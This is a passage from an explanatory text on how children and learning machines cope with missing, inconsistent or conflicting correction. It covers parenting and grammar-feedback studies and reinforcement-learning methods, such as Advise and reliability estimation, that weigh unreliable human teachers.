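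People may do some of this unprompted. The 2026 review of robot teaching described earlier found that people exaggerate their demonstrations for a robot that seems responsive. This could help a robot that infers goals, but a robot that copies movements would learn the exaggeration too, much as a child learns to tap a box that doesn't need tapping.

Even excellent demonstrations leave out what to do after a mistake. If a robot copies each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and its slips are independent, it will finish 100 steps without a slip only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). After a slip, it may be in a situation that a competent demonstrator never got into, such as a plate tilting in its gripper or a guest reaching for a fork that is no longer there. Teachers give corrections in these situations. A teacher who names the right move, as in the grid of colored cells, gives a one-step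 demonstration. A person who takes hold of the robot's arm and redirects it, as people did in the 2025 experiment with the colored shapes, also demonstrates how to recover.

That experiment also gives a reason to begin with demonstrations. People corrected a larger share of the competent robot's failures than of the weak robot's, so a robot that first learns the basics by watching may have a larger share of its remaining errors corrected. It may also receive more unnecessary corrections.

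For norms, demonstrations and corrections also make each other easier to interpret. A helper that has watched the host clear finished plates all evening without asking anyone already knows that plates aren't off limits and that it needn't ask. If it then reaches for a plate too early and hears "No, not yet", it has far fewer explanations to consider than a helper with no earlier lessons.

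## How children learn when correction is missing or contradictory

A host who says "No, not yet" when her helper takes a plate too early may say nothing when it does the same at the next course, or she may thank it because by then she wants to bring in the dessert. Both responses are inconsistent with her first correction, but the helper learns different things from silence and from thanks.

### Ignoring a violation and rewarding it

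Acker and O'Leary (1996), in *Inconsistency of mothers' feedback and toddlers' misbehavior and negative affect*, compared consistent and inconsistent feedback from mothers who were busy on the telephone, when toddlers tend to demand attention. The researchers told some mothers to reprimand every inappropriate demand and others to follow one of several inconsistent patterns.

| Response to half of the demands | Response to the other half | Effect on the toddlers |
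|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | None | No harmful effect |
| Reprimand and positive attention together | None | No harmful effect |
| Reprimand | Positive attention | Many demands and much distress |

Silence would not harm the message learner from the dog-training experiments either, since it ignores silence. But praising it twice would cancel two equally strong scoldings, leaving it as if nobody had taught it anything.

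The results for mothers who combined a reprimand with attention are harder to explain. If a reprimand counts as −1 and attention as +1, responding to half of the demands with both and ignoring the rest averages zero per demand, and so does reprimanding half and giving attention to the other half. A learner that only added up feedback would treat the two patterns alike, but the toddlers did not. Perhaps they kept trying when some demands brought attention without a reprimand. Or perhaps a mother who turns to her child while telling him not to interrupt still makes it clear that interrupting is wrong. Acker and O'Leary blame clear, positive feedback given in response to inappropriate demands, and conclude that it can turn normal toddlers into "terrible twos."

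The result for silence may not apply to every kind of misbehavior. These toddlers wanted attention, so a mother who ignored them withheld the reward. A child who takes a cookie still gets his reward when he is ignored.

*Inconsistent parenting* (Gardner, 1989) looked for inconsistency in ordinary family life. Interview studies had found a strong link between inconsistent discipline and young children's conduct problems, but home observations had found a weaker one. Gardner counted a mother as inconsistent if she made a demand during a conflict and did not follow through. Mothers of preschoolers with conduct problems did this in a larger share of their conflicts than other mothers, and families with more inconsistency had much more conflict.

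The home observations can't show which came first, the mother's inconsistency or the child's defiance, since a child who fights every demand will also wear his mother down. Coercion theory, which Gardner discusses, holds that each reinforces the other. The child learns that protest ends the demand, and the mother learns that dropping the demand ends the protest. Another theory is that children find unpredictable parents unpleasant, and misbehave partly because misbehavior gets a predictable reaction. Acker and O'Leary's experiment gives better evidence about cause, because the mothers responded as instructed rather than in reaction to their children's temperaments, but it covers only demands for attention.

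The two studies also measured different kinds of inconsistency. Gardner's mothers were inconsistent within a single conflict, while Acker and O'Leary's were inconsistent from one demand to the next. A mother who always gives in at the third protest is inconsistent by Gardner's definition but predictable, so her child can learn how long to hold out.

### Whether parents correct grammar

The longest-running debate about missing correction is in the study of language. MacWhinney (2004) traces it to a 1967 analysis by Gold, which compared two imaginary learners. One only hears sentences of the language. The other can also ask an infallible informant whether a given sentence is grammatical. Linguists call the informant's "no" negative evidence.

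Real children seemed to be in the same position as the learner who only listens. Brown and Hanlon found in 1970 that parents' explicit approval or disapproval did not depend on whether a child's sentence was grammatical. A child who says both "mice" and "mouses" therefore seemed to have no way to learn that "mouses" is wrong, since hearing "mice" fits what she already believes and nothing she hears rules out "mouses". Some linguists concluded that experience alone could never make her drop it. Because children do drop it, they argued, children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

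From 1984 on, several studies reported that parents respond differently to errors, although not by saying "wrong". They are more likely to repeat or rephrase some kinds of sentence than others. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, called this noisy feedback and calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably sure it was ungrammatical. He also argued that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all kinds of error. Some of the difference might also come from how repetition is defined. Parents almost always speak grammatically, so their exact repetitions are bound to follow grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones.

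More recent figures show why such feedback looks weak, and where it may be stronger than Marcus thought. In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) searched CHILDES, a large archive of recorded conversations with children, for irregular plurals. Caregivers repeated 38% of the correct plurals and 16% of the wrong ones. If a child thinks "mouses" is as likely to be right as wrong, and her father doesn't repeat it, the probability that it is wrong rises only to about 58% (0.84 / (0.84 + 0.62)).

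Reformulations, which are replies that use the child's word in a different form, such as "Yes, those are mice!", are more informative. Caregivers reformulated 50 of the 197 errors and only three of the 2,221 correct plurals, so 94% of reformulations followed an error. (In the other three, the adults introduced the mistake, saying "childrens" twice and "feets" once.) At a rate of one in four, a child who said "mouses" eight times would have a 90% chance of hearing at least one reformulation. Eight repetitions is far fewer than 85, but this comparison assumes that she notices the difference and takes it as a correction.

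Waller and colleagues consider reformulations less useful, because they also count the occasions when caregivers did not reformulate. Caregivers did not use the word at all after 58% of the errors. Averaged over everything the children said, knowing whether an adult had reformulated a plural raised the chance of guessing whether it was correct by only about two percentage points.

### Putting the right form beside the wrong one

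In *The Contrast Theory of Negative Input*, Saxton (1997) argues that a reformulation works because the correct form comes straight after the child's error, so the child can see that the two conflict and reject her own. To test this, he taught 36 five-year-olds six invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell" and "pold". The children learned better when they tried first and then heard the right form than when they heard the right form and repeated it. A later experiment by Saxton and colleagues found the same over five weeks.

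In a 2003 study described by Waller and colleagues, Chouinard and Clark found signs that children pay attention to reformulations at home. Parents in their recordings reformulated almost half of their children's errors. The children often repeated or acknowledged the new version, and they objected when a parent had misunderstood them. But estimates of how often parents reformulate range from 15% to 48% across studies, most of which followed only a handful of children.

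Evidence that reformulations make errors disappear is weaker. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, followed three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, through more than 9,000 uses of nouns that need an article or a similar word. The children left that word out nearly half the time, as in "See ball". More reformulation by parents predicted fewer correct sentences later, the opposite of what should happen if reformulations worked as corrections. The same was true of errors in questions. Parents may reformulate most when a child is struggling, which could explain the result, but the study still gives no sign of a benefit.

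Morgan and colleagues also explain why a child might not recognize a reformulation as a correction. A parent who hears "He turned the light on" may reply, "Yes, he turned on the light," though both sentences are grammatical. Parents rephrase their own sentences too. A child who took every rephrasing as a correction would often be mistaken, and she would need to know the grammar already to tell which ones were corrections.

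Waller and colleagues had children aged three and four name animals and people in a game. Some heard the right plurals after speaking, while others heard them beforehand. Across two experiments, with 56 and 99 children, correction after an error sometimes failed to help, and it was never better than hearing the right form beforehand. In the same researchers' recordings, only two of 50 reformulated errors led the child to say the word correctly in the next reply. In 43 cases, however, the child didn't try the word again, so those cases don't show what the child learned.

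The results may differ from Saxton's because the children were paying attention to different things. His lesson was about the words, whereas the dream game and most family conversations are about something else. For example, a child telling her father about "the mouses" wants to talk about the animals.

Parents also ask for clarification. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk," hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk." The parent may not have heard, but such questions are more common after errors. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi) tested whether a learner could use them by training small language models on speech addressed to children and then on simulated feedback. The feedback came from a reward model trained on real conversations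 to predict whether a parent would have asked for clarification. Learning to avoid such requests made the language models' own sentences more grammatical.

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, extended the method to other kinds of response. They trained models of this kind on one million and on ten million words. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical, compared with a model trained only on text.

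| Parental response the model learned from | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the structure of the child's sentence | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asking for clarification (counted as negative) | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Responding warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Reusing a structure helped most, as when a child says "I eat" and her mother answers "Mommy eats too." Liu and colleagues think this works because competent speakers naturally reuse well-formed phrases more than malformed ones. This is close to what Marcus dismissed as an accident of definition, but a learner can benefit from the pattern whatever causes it. Staying on topic did harm, probably because parents also stay on topic when they reformulate an error. Warmth made sentences longer but not more correct.

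These models did not have to repeat one sentence 85 times, because the reward model combined evidence from many different sentences. But that evidence came from many families, and a child has only her own. The reward model also scored the sentences the learner produced, whereas real parents let most errors pass. None of these kinds of feedback reliably improved the models' scores on tests of choosing between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, though an idealized reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did. The models may have learned to say safer things without learning new rules.

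### Learning from a word that never comes

Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013) argue in *Error and expectation in language learning* that a child can learn without anyone reacting to her errors, because she can also learn when she expects to hear something and doesn't. They borrow the idea from research on animals. In 1968, Rescorla taught two groups of rats that a tone came before a mild shock. Both groups had the same number of tones followed by shocks, but one group also heard tones with no shock after them. Those rats froze less at the tone, and since everything else was the same, they must have learned from the shocks that did not come.

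A formula that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972 describes this kind of learning:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly a cue makes the learner expect an outcome, and ΣV is the sum of V for all the cues present. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the size of the change. A child who has heard many regular plurals might expect an "-s" with a strength of 0.8 whenever she sees more than one of anything. The sight of mice in particular adds nothing yet. She sees two mice, expects "mouses" and hears "mice". With α = 0.25, the general cue and the cue specific to mice each lose 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Regular plurals like "rats" and "dogs" soon restore the general cue to 0.8, but the cue specific to mice stays at −0.2, so the next time she sees mice she expects the "-s" with a strength of only 0.6. After two more such encounters the strength is about 0.34, even though nobody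 has corrected her and she may never have said "mouses" aloud.

This example is much simpler than Ramscar and colleagues' model, which makes the less obvious prediction that practice with regular plurals will lead young children to say "mouses" more often and older children to say it less often. This is because what a child learns from an experience depends on what the child already expects. The researchers gave children a memory test on items with regular plurals. Afterwards, four-year-olds made more errors with irregular plurals and six-year-olds made fewer.

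The effects of surprise and repetition are hard to separate. *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?* points out that some earlier experiments on sentence structure never compared surprising sentences with expected ones, so the children may have changed their speech just because they had heard a structure many times. The opposite effects at ages four and six are harder to explain by repetition, since both age groups had the same practice.

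Learning from wrong expectations could help with norms. A helper that expects waiters to clear plates as soon as guests pause, and sees them wait every time, has reason to revise its expectation before anyone says "no". But an act that never happens isn't necessarily forbidden. Hearing "mice" is evidence against "mouses" because one replaces the other, whereas a guest who doesn't sing at dinner hasn't shown that singing is wrong.

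### Making inconsistent input consistent

Some children learn from adults who make mistakes. Singleton and Newport studied a deaf boy, known as Simon, who was learning American Sign Language from parents who had learned it late and used several grammatical features inconsistently. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, Simon produced a much more consistent system rather than copying the variation, so he surpassed his teachers without anyone pointing out their errors. His system also differed in some respects from standard American Sign Language.

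*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which Hudson Kam and Newport reproduced this with artificial languages. Over several days, they taught six-year-olds and adults a language in which some elements varied unpredictably. The adults tended to match the proportions they had heard, so if one form appeared 60% of the time and another 40%, they would use each about that often. The children tended to pick one form and use it throughout, which psychologists call regularization.

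If the rarer form is a mistake, children remove it by regularizing, whereas matching the input would pass on their parents' errors. Children are commonly thought to regularize because they can't remember all the variation, but other experiments have found that limited memory doesn't always lead to more regularization.

Children also change input that was consistent. In *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development*, participants learned a language that always put adjectives on one side of the noun and numbers on the other. Adults reproduced this perfectly. Children typically moved both to the same side, and were as likely to choose the order that English doesn't use as the one it does. Children over five were closer to the adults. Regularization can therefore erase a real distinction as well as filter out other people's mistakes.

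How many exceptions can a rule survive? The Tolerance Principle, which *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* describes, proposes an exact limit. A learner adopts a rule that could apply to N words only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

The limit is four exceptions for 10 words and 21 for 100. Above the limit, the learner memorizes each word separately. Only different words count, so hearing "mice" a hundred times adds one exception. Studies of children's grammar support the theory, but applying it to conduct would require deciding what counts as one exception. If a father lets his daughter eat on the couch every Friday, that could count as one exception or fifty a year.

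Regularizing can also mislead a learner of norms, as the couch example shows. "Only on Fridays" is a rule, and a child who dismissed Fridays as noise would miss it. Even in language, variation is rarely random. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* notes that speakers choose between variants according to grammar and social context, and that nobody expects to hear "oral cavity" and "gob" in the same situations. The artificial languages that children regularize, by contrast, were designed to vary at random.

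### Deciding whom to believe

When two people contradict each other, a child can consider which of them has been right before. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed three- and four-year-olds films of two people naming familiar objects, one more accurately than the other. The two then gave different names to an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds sided with the more accurate person even when that person had been right only 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds mistrust anyone who has made a single error, which would include most people at home.

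Whether children take a remark as a correction can also depend on who makes it. In other experiments, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to change an answer after a neutral follow-up question from someone who knew the subject than from someone who didn't. The children may reason that a person who knows the answer would ask only if something were wrong.

It is harder for a child to track how often someone is right about norms. The children in the films already knew what a ball was called, so they could tell when somebody got it wrong. A child whose mother forbids jumping on the bed and whose grandmother allows it has no known answer to check them against. She can ask whether other people agree with her mother, but both adults may be right, each in her own house. Even if she is sure that her mother is wrong, she still has to follow her mother's rules.

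### How far grammar is a guide to norms

Grammar is like the convention for where a fork goes. The choice between "mice" and "mouses" is arbitrary, everyone in the group is expected to make the same one, and few adults could state the rules they follow. Some corrections of speech are also corrections of conduct. *Parental feedback on children's non-conventional versus non-standard language use* (2025) compares how Belgian-Dutch parents respond to children's errors with how they respond to non-standard speech. A parent who objects to a correctly used dialect word is teaching the child how people ought to speak. Research on grammar therefore makes it plausible that children can also learn conventions of behavior from patchy and partly mistaken evidence.

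But parents object to conduct far more openly than to grammar. The American mothers described earlier corrected their toddlers about ten times an hour, mostly with direct commands. A child who hears "Don't hit your brother" doesn't have to infer disapproval from small differences in how often her parents repeat what she says, as the child in Marcus's calculation does. She is also more likely to be thinking about what is being corrected than a child whose father slips the word "mice" into a conversation about mice.

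Examples are a better guide to grammar than to conduct. Adults nearly always follow the rules of their own language, and what most speakers say is generally what counts as correct, so a child who settles on the most common form will usually be right. But what people do can differ from what they approve of, as in the littered parking garage. Children can also learn moral norms from the distress they cause, which is evidence that a grammar mistake like "mouses" doesn't provide. A brother who has just been hit cries whether or not a parent is watching.

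Children also have different motives for breaking rules of grammar and rules of behavior. A child gains nothing by saying "mouses", so once she knows the right word she has no reason to go back. But she may know that she mustn't interrupt a telephone call and still want her mother's attention. If interrupting sometimes gets it, as it did for the most demanding toddlers in Acker and O'Leary's experiment, she has a reason to keep interrupting, however good she is at finding regular patterns.

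## How machines allow for unreliable teachers

Four-year-olds give more weight to a speaker who has usually been right. A machine can calculate how much weight to give a teacher if it has an estimate of the teacher's consistency, C. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a rule for this, Advise. Unlike TAMER and COACH, Advise treats each "right" or "wrong" as a label that may be mistaken, and calculates how likely an act is to be right given all the labels so far.

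### From labels to a probability

Suppose the host has called an act "right" r times and "wrong" w times, and each label has the same chance C of being correct. If the act really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, every "right" was a mistake, and the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r × C^w. When the learner starts with even odds, the probability that the act is right is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Most of the terms cancel, leaving only the lead D = r − w:

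P(right | labels) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones therefore count for exactly as much as three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones.

At C = 0.8, a lead of two labels gives the learner 94.1% confidence and a lead of three gives it 98.5%, so the learner needs a lead of three to pass 95%. Mistaken labels reduce the lead, so on average it takes more than three labels to get there. The averages below count all labels until either "right" or "wrong" is far enough ahead.

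| Consistency C | Lead needed for 95% certainty | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 37 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 136 |

A host who is right 11 times out of 20 has to give about 28 times as many corrections as one who is right 16 times out of 20. Marcus's figure of 85 repetitions for a single sentence reflects a similar problem, since parents respond only slightly differently to good and bad grammar.

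Griffith and colleagues' learner, Advise, also played for points, and multiplied the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience. They tested it on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, varying how often the teacher commented and how often it was right. Three rival methods that turned the labels into rewards each did worse than a learner without a teacher in at least one of the eight tests, while Advise always did about as well as that learner or better.

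The rule assumes that the teacher knows the right act and only slips in conveying it, that the slips are independent, and that the learner knows C. The version in the games also assumes that each situation has only one right act.

Advise keeps a separate count for every situation, which is impractical at a dinner, where no moment repeats exactly. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that applies labels from one situation to similar ones. They tested it on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. With well-chosen settings and every label correct, it collected 35% more reward during training than a learner without feedback. The gain was 15% when three quarters of the labels were correct, and 6%, which could have been chance, when 60% were.

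### Trusting the teacher too much

If the learner assumes that C, the probability that the teacher's feedback is correct, is 0.95 when it is really 0.7, a single "wrong" makes it 95% sure that an act is wrong, but it will be mistaken 30% of the time. It will then seldom try the act again, so the teacher has few chances to correct the mistake. Setting C too low is safer but slower, because the learner then requires more evidence than necessary.

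Griffith and colleagues tested both errors with a simulated teacher whose C was 0.8. A learner that assumed 0.55 did barely better than one without feedback, while one that assumed 1.0 was faster in both games. The researchers recommend erring slightly on the high side, but warn that this can leave the learner with a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare. Their teacher commented on half of all acts over 300 games, so its mistakes had many more chances to cancel out than those of a host who comments twice in an evening.

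Small differences in C can matter a lot to a learner that follows advice more directly. In simulations for *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), learners whose advice was right 80% of the time did about as well as learners without advice, while those whose advice was right 95% of the time did about as well as those with perfect advice. The learner had an "obedience" setting that let it disregard some advice.

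### Estimating each teacher's reliability

A learner can estimate C from the labels themselves. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, do this separately for each teacher:

C = (P × h₊ + (1 − P) × h₋) / (h₊ + h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels the teacher has given an act, and P is the learner's current probability that the act is right. The learner recalculates P from the new C, then C from the new P, and repeats this until the numbers settle. It then averages the results over the acts it has tried.

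Suppose the learner is 90% sure from its own experience that an act is right, and a teacher has called the act "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. The learner's first estimate of C, the probability that a label from this teacher is correct, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With that C, the labels make the learner nearly certain that the act is right, and its next estimate of C is 0.8. If the learner had instead been 90% sure that the act was wrong, the same ten labels would have led to C = 0.2, and it would have taken this teacher's "right" to mean "wrong".

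Reversing a teacher's labels makes sense if the teacher is wrong more often than right. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight teachers with consistencies between 0.2 and 0.9, and the learner's estimates converged on the true values. A teacher with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a consistency of 0.8.

To combine several teachers, the learner multiplies their evidence:

odds that the act is right = Π (C_n / (1 − C_n))^(D_n)

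C_n is the consistency of teacher n, and D_n is the number of times that teacher said "right" minus the number of times they said "wrong". If a host with C = 0.9 says "wrong" once and two guests with C = 0.6 each say "right" once, the odds that the act is right are 1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, or a 20% chance. Under a majority vote, the act would have counted as right. Six such guests would have to say "right" to outweigh the host.

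*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the method. Its learner tracks the uncertainty in each estimate of C and requests feedback only on the acts it is least certain about. In Pac-Man, a learner with C fixed at 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while one that estimated C did well at every level. When the true value was 0.8, however, the learner with the fixed value did better.

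The researchers also tested the full method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with four simulated teachers. The learner that chose its own questions kept a virtual adult's blood sugar in the healthy range for 88.6% of the training period. The figure was 80.4% for a learner that asked at random and 60.6% for one without feedback. Choosing questions made less difference in mazes with many good routes.

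These learners could check their teachers against something independent, such as the score in Pac-Man, but a helper learning table manners has no such score. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025), which is about people paid to label data, lists two ways to judge a teacher besides repeated estimation: measuring how often the teacher agrees with other teachers, and comparing the teacher's answers with known correct ones. A family could do the second by asking the helper's new teacher about a few cases the family has already settled.

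*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same ideas to the people whose judgments train language models. It replaces C with a small table for each person. The table gives the probability that the person will choose each answer (prefers the first text, prefers the second, or no preference) for each true answer, so it can represent someone who calls too many comparisons a tie. The method adjusts how strongly each example affects training according to how reliable its raters are.

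The accuracy of such estimates depends on the number of possible answers. *REALM* (2026) trains a language model and estimates each labeler's expertise at the same time, without seeing any correct answers. It ranked the labelers correctly in all 15 tests. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, it estimated the reliable labeler's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. On a dataset with only two, its estimate was 0.28. "Right" and "wrong" are also only two answers, so a helper might find it easier to judge the reliability of a host who names the correct act than of one who just says "no".

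### What a silence is worth

Advise ignores silence, but silence is evidence whenever a teacher is more likely to stay quiet after one kind of act than after another. Suppose the host says nothing after 70% of the helper's good acts and 30% of its bad ones. If the helper starts by giving an act a 50% chance of being good, one silence about that act raises the estimate to 70%, a second raises it to 84%, and a fourth brings it to 97%.

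The calculation assumes that the host notices every act. If she misses half of them, she is silent after 85% of good acts and 65% of bad ones, and one silence raises the helper's confidence only to 57%. The calculation also assumes that her silences have separate causes. If she keeps quiet all evening because she doesn't want to embarrass the helper, the fourth silence adds no evidence beyond the first. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) cites an algorithm that allows for teachers who aren't paying attention.

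Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a teacher's silence with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an act with probability ε, says nothing about an act she thinks is right with probability μ₊, and says nothing about one she thinks is wrong with probability μ₋. This gives:

P(silence | right act) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong act) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

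If μ₊ is larger than μ₋, as with the host, silence suggests approval. If it is smaller, silence suggests disapproval. (Both statements assume that she is right more often than not.)

The researchers had people train a virtual animal or object, usually a dog that had to chase rats away, and recorded which trainers stayed silent and when.

| How the teacher responded | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid online workers (519 sessions) |
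|---|---|---|
| Usually responded to both right and wrong acts | 41% | 86% |
| Usually rewarded right acts, usually silent after wrong ones | 55% | 11% |
| Usually punished wrong acts, usually silent after right ones | 3% | 1% |
| Usually silent after both | 1% | 2% |

The researchers had deliberately recruited some dog trainers as volunteers, and many dog trainers prefer to teach with treats. Few people in either group taught as the host does. In the Canadian homes described earlier, by contrast, parents often objected to bad conduct but hardly ever praised good conduct. A robot that learned what silence means from these dog trainers could therefore misread a family's silence.

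Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL can infer a teacher's feedback habits during training. Once it has learned the correct action in some situations, it checks how often the teacher responds there and uses that rate to interpret silence elsewhere. In a study in which 26 people finished training at least one dog, I-SABL learned all 12 correct actions in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence.

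The same studies provide rare figures on how often real teachers make mistakes. Explicit feedback was wrong about 8.5% of the time among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the online experiments, which corresponds to C of about 0.92 and 0.97. Everyone could see which way the dog should run, so these were mostly slips, such as pressing the wrong button. Teachers of norms also have to decide what is right, so their error rates may well be higher.

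*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the Advise approach with 26 people. They watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they left 30% of the actions unlabeled. The learner then played 1,000 games using their labels and its own experience, assuming that C was 0.7. The table gives its average score per game.

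| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People given no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher was, by a reasonable standard, less accurate than the volunteers, although the researchers had expected it to do best. It never pressed the wrong button, but it marked every way to win except one as wrong, while the volunteers seemed to approve of any sensible move.

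Treating people's silence as "good" improved learning further, even when the researchers had told people that silence would mean "bad". But the videos showed better play than random moves, and a learner trained with every action in them labeled good did significantly better than one trained with every action labeled bad. Treating silence as "good" may therefore have helped because the learner repeated what the videos showed, whatever people meant by their silence.

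A teacher's silence is stronger evidence that the learner is doing well enough when the teacher has to act to prevent damage. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) had an expert driver supervise a self-driving car and take over whenever it was about to go wrong. Their algorithm treats driving without interruption as good enough, the moment before a takeover as bad, and the driver's recovery as a demonstration. The car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of the expert's driving. The driver had to watch constantly, and a crash would have done damage. A host has less reason to step in over a plate, and in the experiment with the colored shapes, people left about one in nine of a weak robot's failures uncorrected.

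### Errors that more corrections don't remove

Two hosts might each be right 80% of the time but make different kinds of mistakes. The first errs at random. The second sits behind a vase that hides the far end of the table, where a fifth of the guests sit, and always misjudges their plates. Advise treats the two hosts alike because C is 0.8 for both. With enough corrections from the first host, the helper learns the right act everywhere. Three labels from the second host for the far end make the helper 98.5% sure of the wrong act there, and each further label makes it surer.

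| Problem | Example | Effect of more corrections | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The host is tired and sometimes says "no" by mistake | The mistakes cancel out | Counting labels and allowing for C |
| Systematic error | The host can't see the far end of the table | The learner grows surer of the mistake | A teacher with a better view, or cases with known answers |
| Disagreement | The host and her mother have different rules | The learner gets a more precise average of the two rules | Learning each person's rule separately |

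Repeating a question exposes only random error. If the helper asks the tired host about the same plate twice, her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while the host behind the vase will give the same wrong answer each time. To train language models, *RAR^2* (2026) collects several verdicts on each scoring criterion, estimates how stable they are and drops the unreliable criteria. The resulting scores agreed better with those of human experts, though a judge who makes the same mistake every time would still look reliable.

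Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that errors may not be independent, since someone who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again. A reviewer of the Advise paper raised another objection, in a review published by NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared. Trainers who teach in stages, as with the pigeon and the button, stop rewarding an early step once the animal has learned it. If a trainer calls that step "right" five times and later calls it "wrong" five times, Advise is left with a lead of zero, as if she had said nothing, even though she followed her plan perfectly. For such teachers, the age of a label matters as well as its content. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that changing feedback in this way is useful because it gives the learner a direction at every stage.

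A learner can correct for a bias if it knows what the bias is. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, by Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, replaces the single C with separate probabilities for labels after good and bad acts. Suppose a lenient host says "right" after 95% of good acts and 60% of bad ones, and "wrong" the rest of the time. A helper that starts from even odds will be only 61% sure that an act was good if she says "right", but 89% sure that it was bad if she says "wrong". The helper needs evidence other than her labels to discover that she is lenient.

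A person may also be reliable on some kinds of question and not on others. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, from a statistical perspective, of how language models are trained on people's judgments, criticizes methods that give each person one fixed reliability score. A separate score for each end of the table would solve the problem of the vase, but the helper would have fewer corrections for estimating each score. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz instead designed REPaIR, an algorithm that estimates over time how to revise imperfect feedback, and demonstrated it on a physical robot.

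### Teachers who hold different norms

Two people can give opposite labels without either making a mistake. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, by Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, ten graduate students gave feedback to a virtual robot that could reach its goal by two equally good routes, one of them lined with pits. Six said they preferred the safer route. The other four had no preference, and one of those four wanted the robot to know more than one path. A learner that treated their feedback as noisy versions of a single standard would have missed this difference.

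Methods that judge teachers by how much they agree with one another can handle such cases badly. Suppose three members of a family want each plate cleared as soon as its owner has finished, but a grandmother thinks it rude to clear any plate until everyone has finished. All four apply their standards consistently. A learner that assumes a single standard will probably side with the majority and estimate the grandmother's C at close to zero for this rule. It will then reverse her labels and count her objection to an early clearing as further evidence in favor of it.

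Averaging doesn't help much either. If two people held each view, a helper that averaged them might clear finished plates once half the guests were done, which would be too late for two of its teachers and too early for the other two. The helper needs to learn both rules and whose table each applies to, much as Cobot learned each user's preferences separately. That takes more corrections, because what one person says is no longer evidence about what the others want.

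The learner cannot tell a consistent dissenter from someone who is consistently mistaken if it has only their labels. The grandmother and the host behind the vase both give steady answers that conflict with everyone else's. If the helper explained the situation, the host would take back her correction once she saw the plate, but the grandmother would not.

The 2026 review of human feedback describes models in which a person's reliability depends on their characteristics. According to the review, it is an open question when a learner can recover people's different standards from a few noisy and conflicting comparisons.

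### Learning from what a group punishes

A learner can also watch how members of a group correct one another. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built software agents that do this in two computer games. An agent can zap any other agent within range, which freezes it for a while, and every agent sees all the zaps. Whenever an agent could have zapped another and didn't, the others count this as approval.

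Each agent trains a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish or tolerate a behavior. The agent also receives a small internal reward for zapping someone whose behavior the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for zapping anyone else. It therefore learns both to obey the group's norms and to enforce them.

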